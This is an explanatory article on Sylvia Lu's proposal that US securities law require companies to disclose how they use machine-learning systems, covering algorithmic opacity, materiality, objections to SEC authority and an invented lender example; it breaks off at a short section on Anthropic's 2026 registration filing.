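# Sylvia Lu's "Algorithmic Opacity, Private Accountability, and Corporate Social Disclosure in the Age of Artificial Intelligence"

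## The article, algorithmic opacity and US company disclosure

In *Algorithmic Opacity, Private Accountability, and Corporate Social Disclosure*, the legal scholar Sylvia Lu (2021) proposed that US securities law should require companies to report on the machine-learning systems they use, which are programs that learn patterns from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Lu blamed the secrecy around these systems on US disclosure rules that take too little account of what people affected by a company need to know. The new disclosures would be modelled on those that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that oversees US securities markets, already requires of public companies.

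Lu posted the article on SSRN, an online repository for academic papers, in June 2020 and last revised it there in January 2021. The Vanderbilt Journal of Entertainment & Technology Law (2020) published it in volume 23, issue 1, pages 99 to 159. The journal dates the issue Fall 2020, but the article is usually cited as 2021. Lu was then at the University of California, Berkeley, School of Law, and earned a master's degree there in 2020 and a doctorate in 2023. Lu's (2026) curriculum vitae lists a master's paper on the same subject, supervised by the law professor Sonia Katyal. It also lists a 2020 prize that the article won for best Berkeley submission to the Berkeley Technology Law Journal's writing competition. After two years at the University of Michigan, Lu became an assistant professor at American University Washington College of Law in August 2025.

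### Kinds of opacity

Algorithmic opacity means that outsiders cannot inspect how a company's algorithms work or what they do. Lu returned to the definition in a later student-written article on EU law, *Data Privacy, Human Rights, and Algorithmic Opacity* (2022), which described opacity as the technical complexity, trade secrecy and managerial invisibility that keep stakeholders from inspecting "the inner workings and operating results of AI". Stakeholders are everyone a company's conduct affects, including users, workers, communities and shareholders.

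Strictly speaking, these are causes of opacity, and they call for different remedies. The definition covers an algorithm's results as well as its workings. A bank that published its loan model's approval rates for every neighbourhood but not the model, or the model but not the rates, would still be partly opaque.

Technical opacity is the difficulty of explaining what a learned model does. Lu's example is a deep neural network, a program made of many layers of simple connected units. Training adjusts the layers together until the network produces the right outputs. The result is a very large collection of numbers, and no line in it gives the reason for a particular decision. Lu adds that such systems keep changing as they operate, which makes their behaviour hard to predict. That is true of some systems, but many companies freeze a model after training and change it only when they issue an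 update.

Lu also counts an algorithm as opaque when specialists understand it but most consumers, shareholders and regulators lack the training to follow it. Clear writing can fix that problem, but it cannot do much about a model that its own developers are unable to explain.

Legal opacity comes from trade secrecy, the body of law that lets a firm keep valuable information to itself and sue people who take it improperly. The article's example is Google's search engine, whose method of weighing links and ordering results is a well-known trade secret. It would be one even if the method were simple. Under the EU's Trade Secrets Directive, information qualifies if it is not generally known or easy to get, it has commercial value because it is secret, and its holder takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. US law uses much the same elements.

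Lu points out that firms can, in practice, call almost anything connected with their AI a trade secret, including information that would not legally qualify. Outsiders who have not seen the information cannot easily dispute the claim. Companies usually defend opacity by citing trade secrecy or gaming, in which people who know the rules adjust their behaviour to get a better score. In *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, Cofone and Strandburg (2026) argue that decision-makers can use both concerns as cover for serving themselves at society's expense. They propose a test for when decision-makers should have to disclose despite these concerns.

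The 2022 Note adds managerial invisibility, also called organisational secrecy, an idea Lu credits to the legal scholar Andrew Selbst. Outsiders cannot see how a company governs its systems, including how it handles data, who is responsible for what, and what it has done to comply with the law. In May 2021 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told the company's developer conference that every product it built was "private by design". Lu searched Google's privacy policies for an explanation and found one specific technique, federated learning, which processes personal data on users' own devices. Google had not published a list of any other measures, and no rule required it to, though such a list need not have been hard to understand or of much use to a competitor.

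Removing one of these obstacles can leave the others in place. If a lender publishes all the code and data behind the model that scores its loan applicants, the model is no longer a trade secret, but it may still be impossible to understand. The Niskanen Center's *Whither Algorithmic Accountability* makes this point against transparency mandates. The code also does not show whether anyone at the lender reviews the rejections, or prove that the lender used this software on a given applicant. To prove that, someone would have to reproduce the decision exactly from what the lender disclosed, as Lu notes in quoting the legal scholar Deven Desai and the computer scientist Joshua Kroll.

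In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former product manager at Facebook, gave the press tens of thousands of internal documents, which became known as the Facebook Papers. She said the company knew its services were harming users and continued to put profit first. Outsiders learned a great deal about what Facebook's managers knew, but a leak of that sort does not make a trained ranking model easier to explain.

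### What US companies already report

A company whose shares trade on a US exchange must file regular reports with the SEC. The main one is Form 10-K, an annual report that anyone can read on the agency's website. It contains audited accounts and a lot of prose. The SEC's Regulation S-K lists what the prose must cover. Its companion, Regulation S-X, covers the accounts, as the trade publication Governance Intelligence (2026) explains.

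Four of the Regulation S-K topics matter for Lu's proposal.

- Business description. The company describes its main products and services and the markets it operates in. The SEC's guide for investors adds that this part of the form may also cover competition, regulation and labour issues.
- Risk factors. The company sets out the most significant risks to itself or to its securities.
- Legal proceedings. The company briefly describes important pending lawsuits and leaves out the routine litigation that any business of its kind attracts.
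- Management's discussion and analysis. The company's managers explain the financial results in their own words, along with trends they know of that could change them.

In its 10-K, the lender might present the scoring model as a strength of the business and warn, in a sentence or two, that regulators could restrict its use. If applicants had filed a large discrimination suit, the lender would report that. Its managers might attribute a rise in profit to faster approvals. All of this could be accurate and complete by the SEC's standards and still leave a reader with no idea how the model treats applicants. None of the four topics mentions algorithms by name, and whether the lender must disclose more depends on whether the information is important enough to its investors.

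SEC chair Paul Atkins ordered a full reassessment of the regulation in January 2026, complaining that the rules now draw out a mass of unimportant information along with the important (*SEC Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K*, 2026). On 13 November the agency proposed to simplify what companies report about executive pay. The provisions this proposal would amend cover none of the four topics above (*Executive Compensation Disclosure Reform*, 2026). The law firm Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Reforms* (2026) stresses that the proposal is not yet final.

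### Materiality in the US and the EU

Lawyers call information "material" when it is important enough that a company must disclose it. The American test comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's 1976 decision in *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* TSC's shareholders had voted on a plan to sell the company's assets to National Industries, which already owned a large block of TSC's shares. Northway, a shareholder, sued, claiming that the document sent out before the vote had omitted material facts, including facts about National's influence over TSC.

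The appeals court sided with Northway and treated as material any fact that a reasonable shareholder "might" consider important. The Supreme Court thought this too loose and required a "substantial likelihood" that a reasonable shareholder would consider the fact important when voting. The change from "might" to "would" matters because almost anything might be important to somebody. The missing fact must be one that would have carried real weight in a reasonable shareholder's thinking, but the Court did not require proof that it would have changed anyone's vote.

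Justice Thurgood Marshall, who wrote the opinion, feared that a lower bar would lead companies to bury their shareholders in trivia. Atkins quoted that warning in 2026 and described the test as covering investment decisions as well as votes. In both settings, harm to users or workers is material only if it is likely to matter to an investor deciding whether to buy, sell or vote, for instance because it could lead to lawsuits or drive customers away.

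EU law also requires some companies to report their effects on society. The Non-Financial Reporting Directive of 2014, which Lu drew on in the 2022 Note, required large public-interest companies with more than 500 employees to report what was necessary to understand their development, performance and position, and also the "impact of [their] activities". Lu calls these two requirements financial and social materiality. An effect on people's privacy can be socially material even if it never costs the company anything. The EU has since moved to the Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive, which keeps both requirements.

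Google's fines show how much the two tests can differ. By Lu's count, European data protection authorities had fined the company at least €205 million by May 2022. Its parent, Alphabet, had revenue of about $258 billion in 2021, so an investor looking only at the amounts could reasonably have ignored the fines. Under the EU test, the company's handling of people's data matters regardless of the financial effect. Even so, Lu found that Google's 2021 report under the directive did not treat data privacy as one of its principal risks, which suggests that a broader test achieves little if companies apply it to themselves and nobody checks.

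### Corporate social disclosure and private accountability

Corporate social disclosure is company reporting on social and environmental effects, beyond financial results. The 2014 directive required the companies it covered to report on the environment, employees and other social matters, human rights, and corruption. The United States has left much more of this reporting voluntary. Before Lu criticized the American rules, Park (2014) had examined the shortcomings of "social transparency" under US securities law in *Targeted Social Transparency as Global Corporate Strategy*.

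Where rules are weak, private bodies can write their own standards. *Rise of the Shadow ESG Regulators* (ESG stands for environmental, social and governance) examines the Sustainability Accounting Standards Board, a private organisation that drew up voluntary standards for reporting on social and environmental matters. Many of the world's largest investment advisers had endorsed those standards as covering material information, and the article predicts that their endorsement will give the standards legal force. The reasoning follows from *TSC*, because once the biggest investors in the market have said a subject is important to them, a company will struggle to argue that no reasonable investor would care about it. Standards can gain force this way only on subjects that big investors take up.

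Private accountability, in Lu's title, means making companies, rather than governments, answerable for the effects of their algorithms. In the United States, constitutional guarantees such as due process mostly bind governments. Someone denied a public benefit by a state agency's software can invoke those guarantees, but someone turned down by a private lender generally cannot and has to rely on whatever statutes apply.

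The phrase "private accountability" was already in use at Berkeley. Katyal's (2019) *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* examined the relationship between private industry and civil rights to develop new forms of accountability. It proposed, among other things, statements of an algorithm's impact on people and a larger role for whistleblowers. Lu's article concentrates on what companies tell outsiders. This kind of disclosure relies on outsiders to act on the information, since it does not oblige a company to change an algorithm, and some outsiders are much better placed to act than others. A pension fund that dislikes what it reads in a company's 10-K can sell its shares or vote against the board, while an applicant whom the company has turned down for a loan can complain to a regulator or, with enough money and evidence, sue.

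## Why Lu turns to securities law, and the objections

Lu's argument for bringing algorithms under securities law has four premises and a conclusion.

1. Companies use machine learning to make consequential decisions in critical industries, including finance, medicine and transport.
2. Intellectual property law, above all trade secrecy, encourages companies to keep these systems opaque.
3. Opacity hides harms to privacy, equality and safety. It also hides risks to the companies themselves and to their investors.
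4. The SEC's disclosure rules take no account of what stakeholders need to know about algorithms.
5. Securities law should therefore require companies to disclose information about their algorithms.

The steps closely follow Lu's own summary. The conclusion also assumes that the SEC is the right agency for the job and has the power to do it. This assumption is not on the list, and it is the part of the argument most open to attack.

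Few people would dispute the first premise. In the 2022 Note, Lu cites a 2020 survey for the European Commission in which 42% of businesses had adopted at least one of ten AI technologies, and use has grown a great deal since. But the survey counted any adoption, so a company could count as an adopter even if it used machine learning only to filter spam and not to make important decisions about people.

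### Secrecy and the harms it hides

The claim about intellectual property is stronger than Lu needs. The law does push companies towards secrecy. A patent requires the inventor to publish the invention, but patents and copyright give algorithms little protection in the EU, as Lu notes, so companies are left with trade secrecy. But companies would have good reasons to keep quiet even without trade secrecy law. As Lu points out, telling outsiders about an algorithm's bad effects takes time, costs money and may worry customers. Trade secrecy law mostly gives companies a legal means of fighting leaks and a respectable reason for refusing to answer questions.

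Trade secrecy may also protect more than it should. Cofone and Strandburg argue that it benefits society only where disclosure would stop innovators from recovering their investment because rivals could copy the work for free. Disclosure also spares other companies from duplicating the work and lets them build on it. By that standard, a bank has a decent case for hiding its loan model but a much weaker one for hiding how often the model wrongly rejects people, because a competitor could not rebuild the model from its error rate.

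Lu presents the proposal as a response to "increasing AI incidents", several of which the 2022 Note describes. The best known involves Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy whose algorithms processed the data of up to 87 million people without authorisation. Lawsuits and a complaint from the US Federal Trade Commission followed, and the company filed for bankruptcy and closed. Lu uses the case to show that poor data practices hurt companies as well as citizens. Lu also writes that the company's targeted advertisements manipulated swing voters into supporting Donald Trump in 2016, a claim that is much harder to establish than the misuse of the data.

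The Cambridge Analytica case supports Lu's argument less than it first appears to. A private British consultancy would not have filed a Form 10-K, so new SEC rules would not have covered it. Facebook, where the data came from, did file one, and the SEC was able to act against it under existing rules. In 2019 Facebook paid $100 million to settle SEC charges that it had misled investors by describing the misuse of user data as a possibility when it knew the misuse had already happened. The SEC could bring that case without a rule about algorithms because it was alleging a false statement about a risk that mattered to investors.

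A medical example supports Lu better. The Note cites press reports about an algorithm that favoured white patients when it selected people for extra care. The algorithm scored patients' health risks by predicting what their care would cost. If the health system has spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, a model trained on its records will rate the Black patients as healthier. One plain sentence explaining that the score predicts spending, not illness, would have alerted a careful doctor to the problem, even one who didn't understand the inside of the model. But a doctor would look for that sentence in the product's documentation, and probably not in the vendor's annual report.

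Lu's other medical example is weaker. Lu writes that most data on cardiovascular disease came from men, so an AI program may attribute a man's symptoms to heart disease and the same symptoms in a woman to mental illness. The mechanism is plausible, but Lu names no product that did this and gives no count of the patients affected.

The Note also reports that Facebook's own researchers found that 64% of the time, people who joined an extremist group on the site did so because Facebook had recommended it. The company already knew this, but the public did not. A duty to report known effects would have been useful here, without requiring anyone to explain a neural network.

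The Facebook finding also raises a problem for the third premise, which links harm to the public with harm to investors. The two often occur together, as they did at Cambridge Analytica, but recommendations that draw people into extremist groups may also keep them on the site, where they see more advertisements. Fines do not reliably turn harm to the public into a loss for investors. Lu reports that by May 2022 European authorities had imposed at least 1,079 fines under the EU's data protection law, totaling €1.62 billion. That is about €1.5 million each, although the law allows fines of up to 4% of a company's global revenue. When a harmful algorithm makes money and the likely penalty is small, investors have no financial reason to object to it, and securities law is poorly suited to helping the people the algorithm harms.

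### Katyal's alternative

Katyal had similar worries about opacity but thought governments were reluctant to act, and so looked to private industry for remedies. Those in the 2019 article were codes of conduct, impact statements and whistleblowing.

Codes of conduct are the weakest of these, because a company can change its own code of conduct. An impact statement requires more work, since someone has to find out how the algorithm affects people, but it helps outsiders only if the company publishes it. Whistleblowers can reveal what a company would never choose to publish. Katyal pointed to the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, a federal law that gives immunity to people who confidentially disclose a trade secret to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of law.

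That immunity is itself state regulation, so Katyal's alternative relies on the state more than it seems to. The immunity also covers only suspected lawbreaking. An engineer who noticed that a health score actually predicted costs might have thought it unfair without any reason to think it illegal.

Lu's SEC rule, by contrast, would apply to every public company every year and would not depend on an employee's willingness to risk a career. But companies would write their own reports, and Lu accepts in the Note that they may disclose only what makes them look good. Lu would therefore add whistleblower protection to the disclosure rules, which makes the two scholars' proposals quite similar.

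### What companies now tell investors

The fourth premise is the easiest to test, because company filings are public. In *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025), Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues examined more than 30,000 Form 10-K filings from 2020 to 2024, combining keyword searches with closer reading. The share of companies that mentioned AI risk rose from 4% in 2020 to 43% in 2024. Companies wrote most often about legal and competitive risks, but many passages were generic or gave little detail about what the company was doing to reduce the risk.

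The SEC did not add an AI item to the form during those years. The increase came under the general duty to report material risks, and ChatGPT's release in late 2022, midway through the period, probably explains much of it. This counts against the idea that the old rules cannot cover algorithms at all, since companies start to write about a technology under those rules when it begins to matter to investors.

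The law firm Nelson Mullins' *SEC Advisory Committee Joins Public Companies in Seeking AI-Related Disclosure Guidance* quotes company disclosures that reveal little about how the companies' own AI might affect people. Goldman Sachs warned in its report for 2023 that cybercriminals' use of AI "may increase the frequency and severity of cybersecurity attacks". Almost any bank could print that sentence, which concerns criminals' use of AI rather than the bank's. Microsoft told investors that it was putting generative AI into its consumer and commercial products, which is useful to know but doesn't tell users how the AI might affect them.

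Announcements made between annual reports are even more positive. In *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025) studied more than 7,800 AI-related filings on Form 8-K, which companies use to report major events. About two-thirds were overwhelmingly positive and avoided bad news. This is not very surprising, since companies often use the form to circulate press releases and no item on it requires them to report an AI failure.

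For investors, the problem looks mostly like weak enforcement of existing rules rather than a gap in them. Regulation S-K already discourages risk factors that could apply to any business, and since 2020 companies that include them anyway have had to put them at the end, under a heading for general risks. Companies still have a strong incentive to be vague, because a specific claim about how a model performs might turn out to be wrong. US law also protects many forecasts from lawsuits if the company attaches meaningful warnings, so lawyers add warnings freely.

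The SEC has put some pressure on companies under the existing rules. According to Mondaq's *10 Takeaways for Addressing Artificial Intelligence in 10-Ks*, SEC staff have written to companies asking them to define terms such as "artificial intelligence", "deep learning" and "large language models". An investor cannot judge a company's claims about AI without knowing what technology the company is referring to.

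Strauss and colleagues ask the SEC to explain which AI risks are material and to punish exaggerated claims about AI. They also want new rules that would add an AI-incident item to Form 8-K and a standing section to Form 10-K on each company's AI strategy, governance, risks and dependencies. Their model is the SEC's 2023 cybersecurity rule, which generally gives a company four business days to report an attack after deciding that it is material. A similar rule for AI would fill a gap in disclosure, but companies would still decide what to report based on what matters to investors.

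Better enforcement would not do much for loan applicants, since a lender that followed every current rule could still leave unfair treatment out of its disclosures if the treatment was unlikely to cost it much. The rules therefore leave a gap for stakeholders who are not investors, and the fourth premise is correct as Lu words it. But the gap is deliberate, because Congress set up the SEC mainly to protect investors. The rules' neglect of everyone else does not show that the SEC should be the one to fix it.

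### Whether the SEC should do this, and whether it can

Rose, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, was responding to many proposals for the SEC to require environmental, social and governance reporting. Rose argues that the proposals are so broad and vague that they hide the controversial choices the SEC would have to make. The SEC would face the same choices if it required algorithmic disclosure.

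One objection concerns the purpose of a corporation. Lu lists stakeholder interests and sustainability among the principles that should guide disclosure. People who think managers should serve only shareholders, within the law, will see this as using reporting rules to change what companies are for. A second objection concerns who should run companies. Once a company has to publish how it governs its algorithms, activist shareholders can use that information to campaign on questions that boards have usually decided. A third concerns the role of the states. American companies choose which state's corporate law will govern them, and some scholars think that competition among states for their business improves the law. Federal reporting rules designed to change how companies behave would weaken that competition. Others think the competition mainly benefits managers and would not object to weakening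 it.

Rose's question about lawsuits is the most awkward for Lu. In a fraud-on-the-market class action, investors can sue over a false public statement without showing that they read it, on the theory that it distorted the price at which they traded. Suppose a lender writes in its 10-K that it regularly tests its model for bias, the claim turns out to be false, and the shares fall. Investors who bought at the inflated price can sue, and the money comes from the company or its insurers, so its current shareholders bear much of the cost. The rejected applicants get nothing. The threat of such suits might make lenders more honest, but it also gives them another reason to write statements too vague to be false, which the 10-K study suggests they know how to do.

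None of this proves that the SEC lacks the power to act. Corrigan has argued that the securities statutes allow rules that serve financial and social ends together, and some of their wording supports that reading. The Securities Act of 1933, which covers companies selling new securities, lets the SEC require information "in the public interest or for the protection of investors". The "or" suggests that the public interest is a separate ground for requiring information.

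There are two problems with relying on the phrase "public interest." First, the provision of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 that covers annual reports refers to protecting investors and ensuring fair dealing in the company's securities, but does not mention the public interest. A supporter of Lu's proposal could reply that annual reports update information companies first provide under broader wording, but that argument is not easy to make. Second, the Supreme Court has read the phrase narrowly. In *NAACP v. Federal Power Commission* (1976), it held that "public interest" in a regulatory statute takes its meaning from the purposes of that statute and does not license an agency to promote the general welfare. Since 2024, courts also no longer have to defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law.

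The safest legal course would be to justify algorithmic disclosure by its value to investors and treat any benefit to the public as a bonus. Corrigan's argument would allow this. But the SEC would then have to drop the disclosures that matter only to users and workers, which set Lu's proposal apart from ordinary securities regulation.

The SEC's experience with climate change suggests that even disclosure rules meant to serve investors can fail. In March 2024 the agency adopted rules requiring companies to report material climate risks and requiring many larger ones to report their greenhouse gas emissions when material. It said investors needed this information, and large investors had been asking for it for years. States and business groups sued, the SEC put the rules on hold the following month, and in 2025, under new leadership, it stopped defending them in court. In May 2026 it proposed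 to rescind them and to narrow companies' reporting duties, though the proposal has no legal force unless the commissioners vote to adopt it. An agency that no longer wants to require climate information for investors is very unlikely to start requiring reports on algorithms for the benefit of people who own no shares.

Even under a friendlier SEC, regular reporting duties would fall mainly on public companies, and a private company could build or use the same algorithms without filing a 10-K. Strauss and colleagues want to reverse changes in the JOBS Act of 2012 that let private companies take on many more shareholders before they have to report. Reversing them would require some large private companies to report, but not a small vendor with a handful of owners whose hiring software screens applicants for hundreds of employers.

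### If the SEC route is closed

The first three premises do not depend on the SEC, so they would hold even if the agency considered wider disclosure and rejected it. Companies would still use opaque systems for important decisions, trade secrecy would still protect them, and some harms would stay hidden. The rejection would make the fourth premise more clearly true. Only part of the conclusion would fail, because the argument would still support requiring disclosure, but someone other than the SEC would have to require it.

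Congress could order the SEC to act, as it did in 2010 when it told the agency to make companies report their use of minerals that finance armed groups in and around the Democratic Republic of the Congo. An express command would settle most of the dispute over authority, but not objections based on free speech. A federal appeals court later struck down part of the minerals rule on those grounds because it forced companies to describe their own products in terms they objected to.

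Laws for particular industries may be more promising, and some already do part of what Lu wants. Since 2021, the US road safety regulator has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving systems, and it publishes the data. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that rejects an applicant must give its reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. These duties apply to private companies as well as public ones, and the information reaches people who can use it.

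An applicant can't learn from a letter of reasons how the lender treats everybody else. Outsiders need figures on all the applications to work that out. The Home Mortgage Disclosure Act of 1975 already requires most mortgage lenders to report these, including each applicant's race, the property's location and the lender's decision. Researchers can use the published data to look for discrimination whether a neural network or a loan officer made the decision. Federal law imposes no similar duty for car loans or credit cards.

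## What companies would have to disclose

Lu's framework would require companies to disclose information about their algorithms in four sections they already write for their 10-K: the business description, legal proceedings, risk factors, and management's discussion and analysis (pp. 135–153). Lu also sets out principles for how much a company should disclose and to whom. In the SSRN abstract, Lu wrote that the mechanism "incentivizes" companies to disclose, but the journal version uses "requires".

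### The four principles

Of Lu's four principles, the one on stakeholder interests would change current law the most. Under *TSC*, a lender deciding what to put in its 10-K asks what a reasonable investor would consider important. Under Lu's principle, it would also have to ask what matters to its applicants and staff. Workers may want to know which jobs a new system will replace, while shareholders may want the company to withhold that information for as long as it can. The principle requires the company to consider both groups but includes no rule for choosing between them when their interests conflict.

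Sustainability considerations are harder to define. In the 2022 Note, Lu mostly used "sustainability" to mean a company's ability to stay lawful and profitable over the long term without harming the people around it, rather than the word's usual environmental sense. This category mainly adds a longer time horizon. A lender, for example, would report risks that might take ten years to appear, such as customers gradually losing trust in automated decisions. Much of this overlaps with stakeholder interests, and the framework would probably lose little if Lu merged the two.

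Comprehensible disclosure would require companies to explain what their AI systems are designed to do, and how well they do it, to readers with no technical training. Lu expects this to reduce technical opacity only as far as possible, and stresses the link between a system's inputs and outputs. For example, a lender could say that its model tends to give lower scores to people who have moved recently. That summary may be honest but still wrong about a particular applicant, because a neural network can treat a recent move differently depending on the rest of the application.

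The principle of minimum necessary disclosure limits the others. A company would report only the critical facts about its use of AI, and only where they raise public concerns. Full disclosure could expose trade secrets and personal data, and too much information can be as unhelpful to readers as too little. Lu quotes an account of a 2015 Stanford University study of institutional investors. Most of them found proxy statements, the documents companies send out before shareholder votes, too long and too difficult to read, even though reading such documents was part of their job.

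### Two layers

Lu's double-layered disclosure would give the public a partial report, published regularly and written according to the principles above. A competent authority could get everything, including source code and databases, but only when it needed them for an investigation. Lu expects such cases to be rare and would require the authority to keep what it learns confidential. American courts do something similar with protective orders, which let the other side in a lawsuit examine a trade secret without making it public.

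Lu would place the duty to publish on large companies that develop AI-based products or services, because they profit from the technology and can best bear the cost. Limiting the duty to developers leaves out the many lenders that buy their scoring models from vendors, even though a bought model affects applicants just as much as one built in-house.

No American agency is the obvious choice for the competent authority. The SEC's staff are used to judging accounts and prospectuses. Examining a credit model is closer to the work of bank regulators, who already inspect banks' records in confidence. Even a capable agency could examine only what the company had kept. If a lender has replaced its model since rejecting an applicant and didn't save the old version, nobody can rerun the decision.

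### The four topics

**Business description.** Companies now describe their main products, services and markets. According to Weil's *SEC Disclosures of Artificial Intelligence Technologies* (2023), a law firm's memo, no SEC disclosure requirement explicitly mentioned AI, though several sections of the 10-K arguably called for companies to discuss it. Lu's additions (p. 138 onward, with a fuller version in the Note) ask a lot for a proposal based on minimum disclosure. Companies would say which products use AI, what techniques they rely on and how they handle the data. If a system makes decisions about people, the company would also report where the data came from, how it selected the data, which variables matter, the reasoning behind the decisions and what harm to users it expects.

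The SEC's Investor Advisory Committee asked for less than Lu does in December 2025. According to The D&O Diary's *SEC Investor Advisory Committee Recommends AI-Related Disclosure Guidelines* (2025), the committee wanted companies to disclose how their boards oversee AI, if at all, how they are deploying it, and any material effects on their operations and on consumers. A draft of the recommendation placed these disclosures under existing items of Regulation S-K, including three of the four that Lu uses. Atkins and a fellow commissioner, Hester Peirce, signalled that they saw no need for AI-specific guidance.

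**Legal proceedings.** Companies don't have to disclose routine litigation or, generally, damages claims worth no more than a tenth of their current assets, which is an enormous sum for a large company. Lu would have them report proceedings that concern AI or data privacy, explain how these affect their finances and describe what they are doing to comply with the law. Most lawsuits are already public, so trade secrecy is a weak reason not to report them. But this requirement would miss harms that nobody has noticed or can afford to fight over. Many consumer contracts also send disputes to private arbitration, where each customer must bring a case individually, and Lu's rule would do more good if it covered those cases too.

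**Risk factors.** The current rule covers risks to the company and its securities. Lu's additions, on pages 145 and 146, would cover risks to other people. In the Note, Lu turns them into questions about how the company defines the risks from its AI, which of its practices could foreseeably break privacy law, and what it expects over the short, medium and long term. The company would also say how past incidents affected customers and citizens, what it has done to prevent a recurrence, and how often it reviews its systems. Lawyers can answer the forward-looking questions with generalities, but the questions about past incidents and the frequency of reviews have factual answers that someone could check later.

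**Management's discussion and analysis.** Managers now use this section to explain the financial results and any known trends that could change them. Lu's Note follows the headings of European law and has no section of this name, but some of the financial facts Lu asks for would fit here, such as how much revenue comes from AI and how much regulation costs the company. Managers could pick flattering measures unless somebody set standard ones. Strauss and colleagues belong to a project whose members hope to write "Generally Accepted AI Management Principles", modeled on accounting rules.

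### An illustration: the lender's two reports

Suppose that a listed lender uses a machine-learning model to score applicants for personal loans. The lender, its figures and its wording are all invented. Its 10-K now contains this risk factor:

> We use artificial intelligence and machine learning in our business. These technologies are complex and evolving rapidly, and flaws in them could produce inaccurate or biased results, which could harm our reputation, lead to litigation or regulatory action and adversely affect our results of operations.

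Although nothing in the paragraph is false, a reader cannot tell from it whether the model handles 1% of applications or all of them, or whether anyone has checked it for bias. Under Lu's framework, the public report might contain the following.

| Topic | What the lender would publish |
|---|---|
| Business description | The model decides 450,000 of our 500,000 applications a year without a person. It predicts whether an applicant will fall three months behind on payments within two years. It uses income, debts, repayment history and time at the current address. We trained it on loans we made between 2018 and 2023. |
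| Legal proceedings | Three rejected applicants over the age of 62 have sued us for age discrimination, claiming $200,000 in total. A state regulator has asked for our records. |
| Risk factors | We review the model twice a year. In a two-year test, we lent to 4,000 randomly chosen applicants whose scores fell just short. Among those aged 62 or over, 94% kept up their payments, compared with 88% of younger borrowers. The model appears to underrate older applicants, and we are retraining it. |
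| Management's discussion and analysis | The model increased our lending by 6% and saved $9 million in staff costs. Retraining it and reviewing past rejections will cost about $2 million. |

The test loans are there because a lender can count its bad loans but doesn't know which of the people it rejected would have repaid. To count its wrongful rejections, it has to lend to some of the people its model would turn away, or find out how they fared with other lenders. If a rule only required lenders to publish their error rates, they would have to guess how many people they had wrongly rejected.

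Age is also a convenient choice because lenders know it. Federal rules generally bar them from asking about race on non-mortgage loans, so a comparison by race would usually rely on estimates from names and addresses.

The second layer would apply if a regulator investigated the age gap. The lender would hand over the code, the training data, the disputed applications and the version of the model that scored each one. Investigators could rerun the decisions, changing one input at a time. They might find that the model gives lower scores to people with little recent borrowing on record, including those who paid off their mortgages years ago. The public would learn the finding but not see the code or anyone's application.

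### Trade secrets

The public report would also show competitors which data predict repayment, which the lender spent money working out, and applicants who knew the variables could try to game the score. Lu responds that the most sensitive material would go only to an authority bound to secrecy, and that the facts in the public report may not qualify as trade secrets. If they do, the EU's Trade Secrets Directive makes an exception for disclosures that protect a legitimate interest recognised by law, which Lu thinks may include privacy.

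The argument from the directive does not apply in the United States, where trade secrets can count as property under the Constitution. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that the government might owe Monsanto compensation for disclosing pesticide data it had submitted while the law promised confidentiality, but not for data it submitted after the law warned that disclosure was possible. A new SEC rule would give companies a similar warning, and they would be reporting in return for access to public markets, so Lu's public layer would have a fair chance of surviving a constitutional challenge.

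Cofone and Strandburg (2026) would decide whether a company can keep a system secret by looking at its "error profile", the pattern of mistakes the system makes. A lender can lose the whole loan when it wrongly approves someone, but only the profit on the loan when it wrongly rejects someone, so it will lean towards rejection. If the wrongful rejections fall mostly on one group, secrecy may be protecting a shortcut rather than a valuable invention. In such cases, Cofone and Strandburg would presume that the company should disclose, perhaps in stages or in different forms for different audiences.

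But the company holds the error figures, so outsiders cannot apply the test until it discloses some information. Lu's public layer of disclosure could provide it. If the lender had to publish its age comparison every year, a gap of six percentage points would give a regulator a reason to ask for the rest.

### How much is enough

Proposals for transparency often ask for the variables that an algorithm uses and the weight it gives to each. Yoo (2024), in *Beyond Algorithmic Disclosure for AI*, argues that a meaningful disclosure regime would also have to cover the data that developers used for training, the tests they ran before release and the system's behaviour afterwards. For example, the invented lender trained its model on loans it had already made, so the data exclude everyone its earlier rules turned away. If those rules were hard on older people, the model had few examples of older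 borrowers to learn from, and a list of variables and weights would not reveal that gap.

This criticism doesn't apply to much of Lu's list, since Lu already asks companies to disclose where their data came from, how they selected the data, and what incidents followed. The list is weaker on testing before release. Lu asks companies to evaluate the harms they expect, but a company could do that with a paragraph of opinion, which would be easier to fake than test results.

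Every addition makes the report longer, including the explanations a company must add to make it comprehensible. A specialist would understand "gradient-boosted trees predicting 90-day delinquency" at once, but most applicants would need several sentences to get the same information. A company could often follow both principles by cutting boilerplate, but the principles conflict when readers need context. The 94% in the lender's report, for example, means little until somebody explains the test and the comparison with younger borrowers.

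*Supporting Retail Investors*, a law article on the growing length of company disclosures, describes two proposed remedies. One is a summary page, which would suit Lu's framework well because the explanation could go on the first page and the detail after it. The other is to write for market professionals and rely on them to protect everyone else. This is reasonable for investors, because trading by professionals helps set the price amateurs pay. But a rejected applicant doesn't benefit in this way when a banking analyst reads a disclosure carefully. The article also points to AI search tools, which can summarize long filings. These tools make length less of a problem, but they cannot supply facts the company left out.

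The more serious difficulty with minimum disclosure is that the company decides which facts are critical. A lender with an embarrassing gap between age groups has an incentive to decide that the comparison falls outside the minimum. The SEC could avoid this by requiring every lender to report the same short list of figures, but the list would miss whatever was unusual about a particular lender's model.

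### Anthropic's filing and the companies that do not file

Before a company first sells shares to the public, it files a registration statement, usually on Form S-1, which covers the same four topics as the 10-K. Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, submitted a confidential draft of its statement to the SEC on 1 June 2026 (Anthropic 2026), and the public version followed on 26 October. Securities law already has a confidential stage before a public one, although the SEC uses it to review a draft of the public document, not to inspect a company's code.

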